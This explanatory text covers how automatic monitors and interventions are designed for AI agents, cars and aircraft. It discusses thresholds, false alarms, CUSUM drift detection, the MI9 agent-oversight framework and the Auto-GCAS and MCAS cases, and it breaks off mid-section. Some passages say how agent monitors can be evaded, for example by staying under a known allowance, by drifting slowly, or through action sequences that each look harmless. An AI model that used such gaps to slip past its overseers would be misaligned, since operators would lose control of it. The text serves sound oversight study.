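# Continuous monitoring and automatic intervention in human-AI systems

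## How a monitoring and intervention rule works

A human-AI system consists of people and automated or AI components whose joint behaviour produces an outcome. Examples include a driver with a partly automated car, and a radiologist with software that marks suspect regions on a brain scan and the hospital protocols that govern the use of both. Many such systems include a monitor, which measures continuously and checks whether the system is near or past a limit. When a measurement reaches a set value, called the threshold, it triggers an automatic intervention, such as a warning, braking, a failed payment or a halt in trading. The intervention follows a rule that someone wrote earlier, so nobody decides at that moment whether to intervene.

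The rule is meant to keep the system within safe bounds, which are the states or actions its designers have decided to allow. In many workplaces a person does this job by watching, but a system can act too fast or too often for a person to keep up. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) points out that computers run orders of magnitude faster than people and that this speed is a large part of why anyone uses machine learning, so pausing for human approval often removes the benefit. Some processes leave no time for a pause, and *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the low-level control of a car's fuel injection as an example. Even when speed is not a problem, the number of actions can be. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a command line or a file editor, may call those tools hundreds of times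 in one job, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that an operator who sees every call may miss the one that matters.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers classify these arrangements by the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens, as when a radiologist signs a report before it reaches the ward. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, an older US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, replaced in January 2023, allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than people when intercepting sudden or massed attacks on manned bases and vehicles.

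An automatic intervention can take effect without anyone approving or watching it. People may still be able to override it, which means to cancel, resist or switch it off, and they may read the record afterwards. The rule may also escalate the case, either by passing it from the machine to a person or by moving from a mild response to a stronger one.

The labels are less informative than they look. "In the loop" can mean that someone set the goal, approved a plan, confirmed a transaction or inspected the final product, and a person who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a command three steps later. Manheim and Homewood add that in some systems the software has in effect made the decision, and a person approves it only to give the appearance of oversight. People who face the same approval prompt all day also stop reading it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, wants the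 Department of Defense to stop assessing AI by these labels and to ask instead how, and to what extent, people keep control of a process. That seems right, though the labels remain a useful shorthand for who must act before something happens.

### From measurement to action

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models human oversight as a control loop. Overseers monitor a task, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and the effects of the intervention feed into the next round of monitoring. An automatic rule follows the same loop, except that the decision is made in advance.

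*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework developed in the model-risk department of the bank Barclays for supervising AI agents, gives a small example in which an agent may send money only if a manager approves within 60 seconds. The *measurement* is a stream of event records, one for each thing the agent does. When a bank transfer is recorded, the rule moves from "idle" to "pending approval". This state is the *estimate of danger*, because the transfer is not yet a violation but may become one. The *comparison* is between the time elapsed and the 60-second limit. If no approval has arrived by then, the *action* is to pass the case to a controller that picks a response. If the manager approves in time, the system clears the completed pattern and *returns to normal* until the next transfer.

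Each step can fail. Wang and colleagues concede that some agents expose only their outward actions, which leaves the monitor with no record of changes in their plans. The estimate is often the hardest part, because danger is seldom obvious from the measurements. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests this estimate with 1,000 sequences of actions in which each early step looks harmless on its own. The monitor gets only the steps before the first openly unethical one. In an admissions case, somebody publishes criteria, revises the weights in a scoring rubric and discusses how applicants fit the faculty, which all seems proper but is preparation for choosing favoured candidates in secret.

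Human annotators averaged 0.907 on F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bad cases caught (the researchers had dropped annotators who scored below 0.3). Gemma3-27B, an open language model, scored 0.839. Three versions of Qwen3Guard, a model built to flag unsafe content, scored between 0.175 and 0.261. The ethical and unethical sequences come in pairs, so a monitor that flagged every sequence would have scored 0.667. A detector trained on open harm can therefore do worse than one that flags everything when the harm lies in where a sequence is heading.

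A rule also needs a way to end the intervention. If it intervenes when a reading rises to 80 and stops when the reading falls to 79, it will switch on and off with small fluctuations around those values, so designers often set the release point well below the trigger. Others let a person decide when to end the intervention.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Interventions range from a warning light on a dashboard to a complete shutdown. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards for agents, lists several in between: blocking an action, redirecting it, rolling it back, capping what the agent may spend, and holding irreversible steps for approval. Stricter rules lower the risk of catastrophe but also block more harmless but unusual requests.

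Shutdown is the most cautious intervention in this range for a factory saw, but it can be dangerous for other systems. An aircraft in flight can't be switched off safely. A trading program that halts halfway through a set of transactions may leave its owner with one side of a bet but not the side meant to balance it. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that oversees risk across a trading desk, and blocking it leaves the desk without that supervision. Even a car that pulls over and waits for instructions depends on someone being there to notice, as Manheim and Homewood note. That assumption fails when the car makes deliveries with nobody inside.

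MI9 has four levels of containment before termination. At the first and mildest level, the agent keeps running while the system collects more data and adds human checkpoints for risky decisions. At the second, the agent may finish its current task but may not make new plans until someone has reviewed it. At the third, it loses certain tools or keeps read-only versions of them. At the fourth, it runs in an isolated copy of its environment, where its tools return realistic answers but its actions have no effect outside the copy. MI9 terminates the agent only for critical violations that these levels have failed to contain.

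### Provable, fixed and dynamic limits

Manheim's 2018 paper distinguishes three sources for the limit, which differ mainly in how much the designers must know about the system.

Complete knowledge of a system's dynamics makes it possible to define a *provable envelope*, a set of states that the system can be shown never to leave disastrously, as long as stated assumptions hold. Manheim's example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of safe driving that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a proof because demonstrating safety statistically is impractical. To show by test driving that a car causes at most one death per billion hours, a company would have to drive roughly thirty billion miles, and start again after any change to the planning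 software.

The simplest RSS rule concerns a car following another in one lane. The rear car must keep at least this distance:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\text{front}}}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is the most it may accelerate during that time. $b_{\text{rear}}$ is the weakest braking the rear car will then apply, and $b_{\text{front}}$ is the hardest braking expected from the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its stopping distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

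If one car follows another and both are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the safe distance is about 41 metres. This assumes that the rear car has a response time of half a second, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 5 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must make the "proper response" defined in RSS. During the response time it may do anything except exceed the acceleration limit. After that, it must brake at 5 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops and the gap is still unsafe, it must stay stopped.

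The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions proceeds by induction over dangerous episodes. No collision can happen before the gap becomes unsafe. At that instant, the gap equals the minimum distance, which is just long enough for the rear car to respond and stop even if the front car brakes as hard as the assumption permits. Each episode therefore ends with a safe gap or with the rear car at a standstill, and the next episode starts from a safe gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later turned the distance rules for cars travelling in the same and in opposite directions into formally verified theorems.

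If the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum of 8 m/s², the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide. Assuming 10 m/s² instead increases the safe distance to 49 metres. With no limit on the assumed braking, the distance rises to 80 metres, because the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as a stationary object, and traffic comes to a standstill. A guarantee can be proved for any parameter values, so someone has to choose how much traffic flow to give up for how much protection. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set the parameters.

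A *fixed circuit breaker* requires no such knowledge. Its designers pick a limit that looks extreme and stop the system when it reaches that limit, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too far. Manheim considers this much weaker protection because the limit isn't based on how the system works, and harmful patterns can develop fully without reaching it.

Manheim's own proposal, the *dynamic safety envelope*, lies between them. Software monitors for signs that conditions have changed, and people revise the limits at their own pace, without approving individual decisions. In Manheim's example, a platform automatically bans propaganda bots and learns from live data. An attacker could craft messages that poison the learning and get innocent accounts banned. A statistical test for sudden shifts in the bots' behaviour could halt the system, or keep the suspicious data out of its training,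 until someone has investigated. An industry body or a regulator could set the envelope instead of the company that runs the system. Manheim offered this as a stopgap without a safety guarantee and knew of no existing system of this kind.

### What engineers have built since 2018

Part of the provable approach is now available to regulators. The engineering association IEEE (2022) published standard 2846, which sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of automated driving must consider. RSS was among the research behind it, according to *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* in Fierce Electronics. The standard is more limited than the theory might suggest. IEEE's working group excludes errors of perception and prediction from its scope and disclaims any guarantee of overall safety. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) lists related methods for robots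 and other machines, including "shields" that filter out unsafe actions and the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, well-tested controller overrides a complex one.

Limits that change with conditions now exist too, mostly in simulation. In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that RSS parameters strict enough for ice restrict a car too much on dry asphalt. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, labels the road surface, weather, daylight and artificial lighting. A fixed mapping converts the labels into two numbers, one for tyre grip and one for how reliably the car can see ahead. The controller, which issues commands 20 times a second, drives within limits computed from those numbers. It completed every trial in the CARLA driving simulator and did better than a conventional controller with the usual fixed limits. However, a model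 revises the limits during the drive, a job that Manheim gave to people. If it labels snow as a wet road, the car's safety proof will assume the wrong road surface.

MI9 comes closer to the original idea. It compares an agent's current mix of actions with a baseline for the same goal. For example, if a trading agent's position sizes keep drifting while its stated goal stays the same, MI9 can cap them until a person has reviewed the case. In 1,033 synthetic scenarios, it detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only 58% of attempts as they happened. Language models wrote the scenarios and graded the results, so the test is weak evidence of how MI9 would perform with agents in a real bank. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes that people set norms, thresholds and escalation rules and approve releases, and that in low-risk uses they review only anomalies or periodic reports.

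### What a false alarm and a miss cost

All of these designs require choosing a threshold. Lowering it reduces misses, which are dangerous cases that the monitor lets through, but increases false alarms, which are interventions when nothing was wrong. A simple formula gives the best tradeoff between the two.

Let $p$ be the probability that the case at hand is dangerous, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a miss, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Intervening is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Holding back is a mistake with probability $p$, at an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Intervention is cheaper when

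$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the system should intervene whenever the probability of harm is above 1%, even in cases that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan (2001) gives the general version of the formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and notes that costs need not be money and can instead be lost time or the severity of an illness.

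Elkan's example of a bank screening card payments shows that the threshold for intervening depends heavily on whose costs are counted. The bank bears the full amount of any fraud it approves, earns 2% on a legitimate payment, loses the equivalent of $20 in goodwill when it refuses a legitimate customer, and gains $20 when it refuses a fraudster, who may then be caught. For a $1,000 payment, refusing a legitimate customer leaves the bank $40 worse off than approving the payment, and approving a fraudulent payment leaves it $1,020 worse off than refusing it. The bank should refuse whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 40/1,060, or about 4%.

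A refusal might also strand a traveller at a hotel desk, at a cost to that person of $300. Adding this to the bank's $40 raises the threshold to 340/1,360, or 25%. If only the traveller's costs count, the threshold is 100%, because the bank pays for fraud, and the bank would never refuse the payment. The payment and the evidence are the same in all three calculations, and only the costs counted differ.

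Real designs also have to choose between missing violations and blocking legitimate work. Wang and colleagues tuned MI9 to minimise operator time and wrongly blocked work. They built its sequence rules so that late-arriving data could cause a missed violation but never a false alarm, because they considered halting legitimate work by mistake to be often the worse error. That may well be true for the firm running the agent, but a customer harmed by an undetected violation might disagree.

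The formula also assumes that $p$ is accurate. Many classifiers (models that sort cases into categories such as "allow" and "block") produce scores that rank cases well but are not accurate probabilities. For these, Elkan recommends finding a threshold by experimenting on data.

### When almost every alarm is false

The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous, affects the quality of alarms more than most people expect. Suppose a service handles one million sessions, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones.

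| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 (0.9%) are real. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 840 hours, and ten other dangerous sessions raised no alarm. To make half the alarms real without missing more dangerous sessions, the engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.009%.

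With that 0.9% in the cost formula, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if a miss costs at least 111 times as much as a false alarm. A discreet warning may meet that condition easily, since a needless one does little harm, but an account ban would not. Graded responses rest on this reasoning, because the less harm an action does when it is mistaken, the lower the threshold at which it makes sense. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, note that base rates and costs are interchangeable here, so doubling the share of dangerous cases has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss.

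Published tests of AI monitors tend to hide how many false alerts the monitors would raise when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of monitors that look for compromised or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that mixed good and bad cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied the share. Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own detectors at more plausible attack rates. One scored 0.879 on the standard measure of ranking, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen hijacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one 88% of the time. But with 2% of sessions under attack, it raised 12.2 false alerts for each true one. The share of alerts that were real ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many harmless sessions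 resembled attacks.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found the same pattern in a detector of failed agent runs. On test data in which 87% of runs were failures, 97% to 99% of the detector's flags were correct. At a failure rate of 1%, only 6% of its flags would be correct. The paper recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. That is sensible for the team, but it makes the threshold depend on staffing rather than on how dangerous a case is. If traffic doubles and staffing stays the same, the threshold has to rise, and the system lets through cases it would previously have stopped, even though they are no less dangerous.

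### Adding up weak evidence

Waiting for more evidence before triggering can reduce false alarms from the same instrument. The CUSUM ("cumulative sum") method, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does this with a running total. After each reading, the monitor adds the amount by which the reading exceeds a chosen allowance, or subtracts the shortfall, but never lets the total fall below zero. It triggers when the total reaches a set threshold.

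Suppose an AI agent normally produces about 10 failed commands an hour. Its operators set the allowance at 12 and the height at 8. From the third hour, the average rises to 14.

| Hour | Failed commands | Excess over 12 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 13 | +1 | 3 |
| 5 | 15 | +3 | 6 |
| 6 | 14 | +2 | 8: alarm |

No single hour looks alarming, and a rule that fired at 20 failures in an hour would not have fired at all. The running total detects the change, but only after four hours of readings. A sudden jump to 25 failures would have triggered it immediately.

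The height sets the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms. Doubling it to 16 would stretch the delay to about eight hours for the same drift. Halving it to 4 would shorten the delay, but two ordinary busy hours with counts of 14 would then trigger an alarm. Raising the height is worthwhile up to a point, because the delay grows roughly in proportion to the height while the average time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. A four-hour delay may be harmless if the agent is issuing commands that fail, but not if it is making unauthorised transfers.

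The allowance also keeps the monitor from detecting small, lasting increases. If failures rise from 10 an hour to 11 and stay there, the running total never builds up, because the monitor subtracts more than it adds. Anyone who knows the allowance can stay under it. If the operators keep updating the normal rate from recent data, a slow enough drift becomes part of that rate. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists this as an open research question: which monitors can detect drift across an agent's whole course of action early enough to contain it?

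### Five questions for any rule

A driver, a trader or a chatbot user usually meets only the last step, the intervention, and sees nothing of the costs, base rates and delays that somebody weighed, or failed to weigh, in setting it up. Five questions bring them into view:

1. What does the monitor measure, and how close is that to the danger itself?
2. Where does the threshold lie?
3. What happens when the measurement crosses it, and how does the system return to normal?
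4. Who chose the threshold, and whose costs did they count?
5. What can the people involved still do: override the intervention, appeal against it, or only wait?

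## Two aircraft systems that take control from the pilot

Two well-documented aircraft systems can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes over American F-16 and F-35 fighters that are about to hit the ground, and the US Air Force credits it with saving more than a dozen lives. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

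### How Auto-GCAS avoids the ground

Auto-GCAS is designed to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't avoid it. A hard turn can drain blood from the brain until the pilot passes out. The inner ear can also mislead a pilot about which way the aircraft is moving. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes roughly half of all F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to collisions with the ground.

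The pilot loads a digital terrain map before take-off. In flight, the software uses satellite and inertial navigation to place the aircraft on that map, and it builds a profile of the highest points ahead. It also keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system, the software leaves the controls alone until the instant this path touches the profile. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) until the aircraft is clear of the ground, and returns control to the pilot.

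Earlier systems measured height above the ground, which is a poor guide to how much time is left. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an aircraft dives at an angle $\Gamma$ and a constant speed $v$, then pulls up at $n$ times the force of gravity. When its path is at an angle $\gamma$ below the horizon, it descends at $v\sin\gamma$ while the path turns upward at a rate of $g(n-\cos\gamma)/v$. Dividing the first by the second and integrating over the whole turn gives the height lost before the aircraft is level:

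$$h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n-\cos\Gamma}{n-1}\right)$$

At 250 metres per second, an aircraft pulling out at 5 g loses about 210 metres of altitude from a 30-degree dive and about 750 metres from a 60-degree dive, not counting the altitude lost while rolling upright. An alarm set at 210 metres would therefore come far too late for the steep dive. Setting it at 750 metres would interrupt the shallow dive more than four seconds earlier than necessary, which is a problem because fighter pilots dive on purpose when they attack ground targets.

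### Why six warning systems failed

Before Auto-GCAS, engineers had put six warning systems on the F-16. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite them. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may respond to it with the wrong manoeuvre. The systems also often warned too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off.

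*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, credits terrain warnings with significantly reducing crashes into the ground across aviation as a whole, but says the benefits have levelled off. The US Navy's Super Hornet fighters already have a terrain warning, yet the Navy has told Congress that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The Navy has since decided to install the recovery system, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

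The designers of Auto-GCAS needed to know how early an automatic recovery could begin before pilots found it a nuisance. In flight tests that began in 1997, with Sweden as a partner, pilots flew towards terrain at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Across different conditions, pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was aggressive and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which such a recovery would clear the ground.

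This limit also explains why a better warning would not have solved the problem. Niedober and colleagues cite earlier research showing that even a pilot who understands the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery. A useful warning must therefore come at least 2 seconds before the last moment, which is half a second earlier than the pilots wanted. Only a machine that acts without waiting for a human can meet the limit.

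### Ranked requirements and the pilot's override

The designers required Auto-GCAS, in order of priority, to do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, not to impede the mission, and to avoid a collision. They put avoiding a collision last because a pilot who finds the system annoying can switch it off, and then it protects nobody. In the formula for thresholds, a lost pilot surely outweighs many needless pull-ups, but the harm from a false alarm also includes the lost protection on all the later flights when the system is off, as the six warning systems had shown.

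Because of this ranking, the system's designers accepted that some ground collisions would still happen. They expected it to prevent up to 98% of those on record. They also had to fit every source of error into the 1.5 seconds, including errors in the map, the aircraft's position and its predicted response to the controls. Burns says the team aimed for a trigger between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds before the last moment, which leaves the pilot too little time to recover alone.

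The F-22 has a cruder version that also pulls up automatically but uses a preset altitude instead of a terrain map. The EurAsian Times describes a case in which the software took control of an F-22 at 4,520 feet above the sea, with its nose 42 degrees down and its speed at 800 miles per hour. The aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water. The formula above predicts a loss of about 2,660 feet for a 5 g pull, close to the actual 2,790. At the initial rate of descent, the remaining 1,730 feet was a little over two seconds of flight. The F-16's pilots would have considered a takeover with that much margin too early.

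The pilot keeps some control. Two arrowheads move towards each other on the pilot's display as a recovery approaches, so a pilot who is awake can pull up first. During the recovery, the pilot can pull harder than the autopilot. The first pilot saved by the system did this, reaching 7 g and levelling out about 1,300 feet higher than the automatic pull-up would have. The pilot can also override the system or switch it off, though the pre-flight checklist for at least one squadron includes checking that the system is on.

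### What pilots thought of it

Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, studied 15 experimental test pilots before the Air Force put Auto-GCAS into regular service. The pilots had all flown with the system and had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. The researchers gave them a questionnaire and then interviewed them, and also watched test missions and attended pilots' gatherings. When asked how much automation they would accept on a ten-level scale, 65% of the pilots chose level 7, in which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did.

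*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), which draws on the same interviews, reports that the absence of false alarms mattered most to these pilots. They also valued the system's reliability in tests and liked that it flew the manoeuvre they had trained to fly themselves. Eleven of them drew how their trust had changed over time. Most first trusted the system less than it deserved and ended only slightly below the level they thought its performance justified.

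The interviews also revealed two problems. First, several pilots thought Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but did not expect to need it themselves, which could lead someone to turn it off. Second, three of the 15 said it would change how they flew, and one reported flying lower more comfortably. The pilots disagreed about the chevrons for the same reason, since a pilot could use them to prepare for a recovery or to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Test pilots from the development side tended to want the chevrons off by default, while those who test equipment for operational use wanted them on.

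Koltai and colleagues warn that the test pilots may have been too positive about the system because they had helped to develop it. The Air Force therefore paid for a four-year study of ordinary F-16 pilots. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of interviews. These pilots generally liked the system and trusted it about as much as it deserved. They tended to blame faults on hardware, and they did not think less of a system, or of a colleague, after an activation. The chevrons again seemed able to change how pilots flew, but neither study measured flying behaviour, so the size of this effect is unknown.

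### How many lives it has saved

The Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS to F-16s in 2014. In the final test programme before that, Air Combat Command counted 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. The latest dated official count of lives saved is in *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022), in which the Air Force Safety Center's chief of aviation safety said the system had saved 15 people. The Safety Center counted 11 F-16s and three F-22s saved. One of the F-16s presumably had two people aboard, since the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots for 11 aircraft.

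Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, accepts only one of the three F-22 cases as a definite save. When it announced a contract to equip Israeli jets, the company said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 10 people and 14 F-16s over the remaining life of the fleet, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*; it has already saved more than 10 people.

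This count of lives saved is more reliable than most. Such counts are usually doubtful because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise, but this system acts when less than a second remains, so there is little doubt that an unconscious pilot would have crashed. There is less evidence for the F-35, which received the software in 2019. About a year after installation began, Asia Times reported that the software had not yet saved any F-35A, the Air Force's version of the jet.

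### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed MCAS to correct how heavy the 737 MAX's controls feel near a stall, the point at which the wing loses lift. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high, the engine housings generate extra lift that tends to raise the nose further. Regulations require the force needed to pull back the control column to increase steadily as an aircraft approaches a stall. Without MCAS, that force would have eased off on the MAX.

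MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It activated when a vane on the side of the nose measured an angle of attack above a threshold that varied with speed and altitude. The aircraft has one such vane on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

The first version of MCAS activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions. Slow flight involves no high g-force, so the engineers removed that requirement. The tail also has less effect at low speed, so they raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per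 second, so the full 2.5 degrees took a little over nine seconds.

That limit applied to each command separately, and the software did not limit their total. If the pilot used the electric trim switches on the control column to raise the nose again, MCAS reset. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, it could issue another full command if the measured angle was still high. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down, but Boeing disabled that function while MCAS was active because MCAS had to work when a pilot was pulling back.

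A vane that stuck at a high reading would therefore trigger one command after another. Boeing's safety assessment rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a category for failures that a crew should be able to handle. The company assumed that pilots would recognise the movement within seconds as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency, and flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser alone, without simulating a failed vane, which would also have set off several alarms.

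The US House transportation committee reports in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic".

### What pilots were not told

Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual. It asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to agree to the omission in March 2016, the same month it expanded the system. The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know about the expansion. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials.

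The reasons were largely financial. Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to move to the MAX after a short computer course, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The House committee found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might increase certification and training requirements. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing trim system.

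An "AOA DISAGREE" message was supposed to warn pilots when the two vanes gave different readings, but because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air with a second-hand vane that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated by 21 degrees. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crew, who had never heard of MCAS, cut power to the stabiliser motor and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Indonesia's transport safety committee noted in its 2019 final report that the crew's log entry did not mention the cut-out switches or the stall alarm, so the next crew did not know what to expect.

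That crew took off from Jakarta the following morning on Lion Air Flight 610. A stall alarm shook the captain's control column almost from the start, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, information missing from the manual, and failures in maintenance and in the crew's handling of the emergency.

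The FAA responded with an emergency directive for crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS a few days later. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019, the left vane on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. It read about 75 degrees while the right one read 15. MCAS pushed the nose down twice, and the crew then cut power to the motor, as the directive required. By then the aircraft was out of trim and flying very fast, with its engines still at take-off thrust. The air pressed so hard on the tail that the pilots could not turn the manual trim wheel. They apparently restored electric power so they could use the motor again, and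 MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

Investigators still disagree about how much the crew contributed. Ethiopia's final report (2022) attributes the crash to MCAS and the bad reading to an electrical fault in the aircraft. The NTSB agreed that MCAS caused the dive, but thought a bird had probably struck the vane. It also wanted the report to say that the crew had not managed the thrust or used the electric trim adequately. Whether a bird struck the vane is less important, because an airliner should survive the loss of one vane whatever the cause.

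### What Boeing changed

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after 20 months, and described the conditions in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

| | At the time of the crashes | From November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One vane | Both vanes; MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
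| Repetition | A new command five seconds after the pilot trims, if the reading is still high | One command each time the angle of attack becomes high |
| Force | 2.5 degrees per command, with no limit on the total | Never more than the pilot can counter by pulling on the column |
| Computers | One flight control computer issues commands unchecked | Two computers compare commands and stop a faulty one |
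| Vane warning | Missing on most aircraft | Works on every aircraft |
| Wiring | Some stabiliser wires close enough for a short circuit to move the tail | Wires separated |
| Manual | No description of MCAS | A description, with new and revised emergency checklists |
| Training | A short computer course | Simulator sessions that include MCAS and a runaway stabiliser |

Airlines also had to test the vanes on each aircraft and fly it without passengers before returning it to service. The European regulator, which cleared the MAX in January 2021, also let crews silence a false stall alarm by pulling a circuit breaker, because the shaking control column had distracted the crews in both crashes.

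### Which differences mattered

The two systems had comparable authority over the aircraft, so something else must explain why one saved pilots and the other killed them. A rough test is to imagine changing one feature of MCAS at a time and ask whether the two flights would still have crashed.

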